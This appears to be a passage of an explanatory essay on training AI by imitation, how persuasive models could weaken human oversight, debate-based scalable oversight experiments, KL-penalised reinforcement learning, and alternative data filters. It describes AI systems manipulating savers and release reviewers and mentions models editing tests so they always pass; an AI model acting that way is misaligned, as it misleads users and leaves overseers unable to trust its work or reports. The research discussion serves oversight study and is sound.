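Suppose savers must choose between a cheap pension fund and an expensive one. If the model recommends the cheap fund, 80% of them later say it was the better choice. If it recommends the expensive fund with a charming explanation, 95% later say that the expensive fund was better. A system using the second expression therefore recommends the expensive fund.

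The plain predictor's answer depends on how often it predicts it will recommend each fund. If it predicts it will recommend the cheap fund 90% of the time, the chance that a saver will later prefer that fund is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 72.5%, and the predictor recommends the cheap fund. If it predicts it will recommend each fund half the time, the chance falls to 42.5%, and the predictor recommends the expensive one. A predictor that doesn't already reliably give good advice can therefore manipulate people unintentionally.

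Supporters of the hindsight approach recognize this problem. They propose training the model on examples in which it could have manipulated someone but didn't, and having a jury of earlier versions and a human reviewer approve any new examples. The jury should catch a version that has drifted from the others. It is less likely to catch a mistake that every version learned from the same data, or one that the human reviewer also finds persuasive.

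### How much harm could a small advantage do?

A model that is only slightly more persuasive than a person could still have a large effect because it talks to so many people. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week. If a system with that many users persuaded one in 1,000 of them, it would change 700,000 minds.

The model would also talk to the people who oversee it, and a modest effect on each of them could greatly weaken their oversight. Suppose three reviewers must all agree before a company releases a model, and each wrongly approves a flawed model 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a flawed model passes once in 1,000 reviews. If the model's own explanations raise each reviewer's error rate to 20%, it passes eight times in 1,000.

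Skeptics reply that there may be a low limit to how persuasive anyone can be. In tic-tac-toe, two careful players always draw, so extra intelligence doesn't help, while in chess there is nearly always room for a better player. Skeptics think persuasion is more like tic-tac-toe, because listeners are unpredictable and resist people who seem to be manipulating them. Politicians famous for their charisma usually rose to power only once or twice, when circumstances suited them. Beyond a fairly low level of skill, salespeople succeed mostly by finding the right customers and making many attempts.

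These are good reasons to doubt that a machine could talk anyone into anything, but weaker reasons to dismiss a small persuasive advantage used on a large scale. If success comes from finding receptive people and trying often, a system with hundreds of millions of users is very well placed to persuade. It can also privately tell each user what that user wants to hear, whereas a politician's speech has to suit the whole crowd.

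In *Import AI 462*, a newsletter about AI research, Clark (2026) says there is definitive evidence that AI systems out-persuade human experts. But a lead over today's best persuaders doesn't show how much larger it could become, and most of the measured effects on attitudes faded within months. People may also become warier of AI-written text, and rival systems may argue for opposite sides. None of this would help a reviewer who hears only from the model under review.

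### Does the check weaken as the model improves?

When people judge answers by how convincing they are, as they do when they vote on replies or decide whether to trust one, a more persuasive model will get more of its mistakes past them. A possible remedy is to have a second model argue the other side, which should help if false claims are easier to attack than true ones.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The AI models arguing for the answers could read the stories, but the judges couldn't. In a debate, two copies of a model defended opposite answers. In a consultancy, a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge's side could ask it questions. The table shows how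 often the judges chose the right answer.

| Judges | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the arguing models more persuasive, mainly through best-of-n selection, in which another model picked the argument it rated most likely to convince the judge. As the models became more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate when a consultant argued unopposed, but more accurate when debaters faced capable opponents, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more.

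As a safeguard, software marked the debaters' quotations from the story as verified if they matched the text. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented another version of the story. They also note that the models had already received training that tends to make them honest, and that the debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the text. Debate might work less well if the debaters were much more intelligent than the judges.

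Later experiments support debate over consultancy in many settings, but the measured benefit varies. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate generally beat consultancy, but described consultancy as a weak comparison because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judges answer alone.

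Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that handicap. They let a model defend its own answer to a programming or logic problem and had a critic agree or disagree. The critic clearly helped the AI judge in three of five pairings, reducing the judge's approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. This may explain why the critic didn't clearly help there, but with only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a long argument may be unnecessary.

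In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate also helped people without specialist knowledge judge statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it close to 50%. Participants chose between two statements, so 57.6% is only a little better than guessing. Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

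The judge's ability may matter more than the debaters'. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges did better in debates as their general ability rose, while the ability of the debater arguing for the wrong side made little difference. Yet Elasky and colleagues, summarizing the same research, note that every form of oversight it tested worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer. Debaters are also better at arguing for what they believe, as the title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) states. That would help judges find the truth only where the models' beliefs are true.

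Most people who use a chatbot have no debate to read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a consultancy, the arrangement in which greater persuasiveness lowered accuracy. A forum can come closer to a debate if someone posts a rebuttal before most people vote, so a developer could keep only the popular answers that had survived a serious challenge. This seems likely to improve on raw votes, but none of these experiments tested it.

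### Is pure imitation too weak to be useful?

A safe model has little value if developers have strong reasons not to use it. Critics of pure imitation argue that it can't reproduce how people learn over weeks and years. A scientist may start out confused about a subject and understand it deeply a decade later. A model trained on her writing can copy what she wrote at each stage, but once training ends, it can learn only from the text it is reading.

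In an online exchange about this problem, one critic proposed a test using the chess program AlphaZero. Researchers would stop its training at a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and train an imitator on the whole record of its improvement up to that point. They would then ask the imitator to continue the improvement to 3500 without further training. The critic was sure the imitator would fail.

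Defenders of imitation replied that a better imitator could copy the learning process itself, testing ideas and correcting mistakes as people do, but over much longer periods than current models can manage. In a board game, a model could write out possible positions, look several moves ahead and revise its estimates of which moves are good. One participant thought a few hundred word fragments could record a Go position, so a model able to read 200,000 fragments at once could process hundreds of positions together. Such a model might still need to update its parameters as it learned. The participants described how this could work but didn't report an experiment, so whether imitation can support open-ended learning remains unresolved.

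Developers can instead add another kind of learning, but then the safety argument no longer applies to the resulting model. Suppose a model learns Pac-Man by copying players who are kind to the ghosts. If its developers then train it to maximize its score, it will soon stop being kind, because kindness lowers the score.

Developers usually try to limit such changes by penalizing a model for moving too far from the original imitator. If $\pi_0$ is the imitator, $\pi$ the model in training and *R* its reward, training maximizes

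$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term measures how different the two models' choices are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If a model always gives an answer that the imitator assigned probability *p*, the penalty is $\beta \ln(1/p)$. For a one-in-a-million answer, that is only about 13.8 times $\beta$, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

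Cohen, Hutter and colleagues write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that all leading language models combine reinforcement learning with a penalty of this kind. They argue that staying close to a model that predicts a trusted person doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. A predictor that is unsure what someone would do in an unfamiliar situation must give some probability to actions the person would never take, and the reward can then favor one of those actions. They propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, although an exact version would require an impractical amount of computing.

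Pure imitation may still be useful without open-ended learning. A model that matched good human work at machine speed could answer ordinary questions, draft documents and help researchers. But a developer that relied on imitation alone would fall behind competitors who also used reinforcement learning, at least on tasks where a machine can check the results.

### Filters other than votes

A developer can choose the texts a model imitates by something other than popularity and still keep imitation's main safeguard, which is that people wrote everything the model copies.

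*Passed tests* are the obvious choice for computer programs. The developer runs each program and keeps those that give the right results, so the filter selects for whatever the tests check. It also works for puzzles, calculations and some engineering problems. Charm has almost no effect on test results, but a flawed program can still pass if the tests don't check for its flaw. The popular Stack Overflow code that turned off the check of a server's identity would pass any test that checked only whether the program connected.

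AI-written programs bring an extra problem. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), AI systems in slightly faulty training environments often edit the tests so that they always pass. Filtering an old archive avoids this, because people who posted code years ago could not have tampered with tests that a developer wrote later.

*Checked proofs* offer stricter selection. A proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows from the rules, however well or badly it is written. This works in mathematics and for properties of software that people have stated in a formal language. But the checker doesn't check whether an author's description of the result matches the formal statement. An author can prove a minor theorem and call it a breakthrough, and a model trained on the whole text would learn from the exaggerated description as well as the proof.

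*Resolved forecasts* are useful because they can reward an honest expression of doubt. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, and the outcome *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, a common penalty is

$$(p - o)^2$$

Suppose two people forecast a series of events, 60% of which happen. The one who always says 90% gets an average penalty of 0.33, while the one who always says 60% gets 0.24. The more confident forecaster scores worse, though the same confidence might have won votes on a forum.

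The filter needs questions with clear answers by a certain date, such as elections, prices and the weather. It also needs a long record for each forecaster, because luck can look like skill. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions at random, about one of them will get all ten right. A forecaster may also be right for a bad reason and describe it beautifully, so the model could learn to give appealing explanations that are wrong. A developer could reduce this problem by training on the probabilities alone, but the model wouldn't learn how to reason about the questions.

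*Blind expert review* covers more subjects, including medicine, law and history. The experts see neither the author's name nor the votes, so fame and an early lead can't influence them. They can also catch faults that ordinary readers miss. The main obstacle is the time it takes. At ten minutes each, the forum's top 10,000 answers would take about 1,670 hours to review, and all million would take a hundred times as long. If the developer uses votes to choose which answers to review, the experts will never see an excellent answer that nobody noticed.

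Experts may also respond to style, because hiding the author's name doesn't hide a confident tone. The developer could have an editor rewrite every answer in the same plain style before the review, keeping any statement of real uncertainty. The experts would still share assumptions, so they might reject a correct answer that contradicted the current view of their field. Elasky and colleagues note that training models to write creatively and design scientific experiments already relies heavily on ratings by human experts or AI models, because programs can't easily check the results.

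*Votes taken after the outcome* are the closest replacement for ordinary upvotes. The forum would ask people to rate an answer only after trying it, so the ratings would favor advice that seemed to work. This suits recipes, repairs and software problems, where the asker can try the answer and see a result within days. Jones and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for optimism, because students who got prompt feedback learned to distrust a bad adviser. But those students found out the correct answer, whereas someone who copies insecure code sees only that the error message has gone.

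A good result can also have nothing to do with the advice. Many loaves rise on the second attempt because the baker has bought new yeast, and a grateful baker may credit whichever answer was most reassuring. The forum could reduce this error by randomly giving different answers to people with the same problem and comparing how many of their loaves rose. That would measure whether the advice worked, regardless of how much people liked it.
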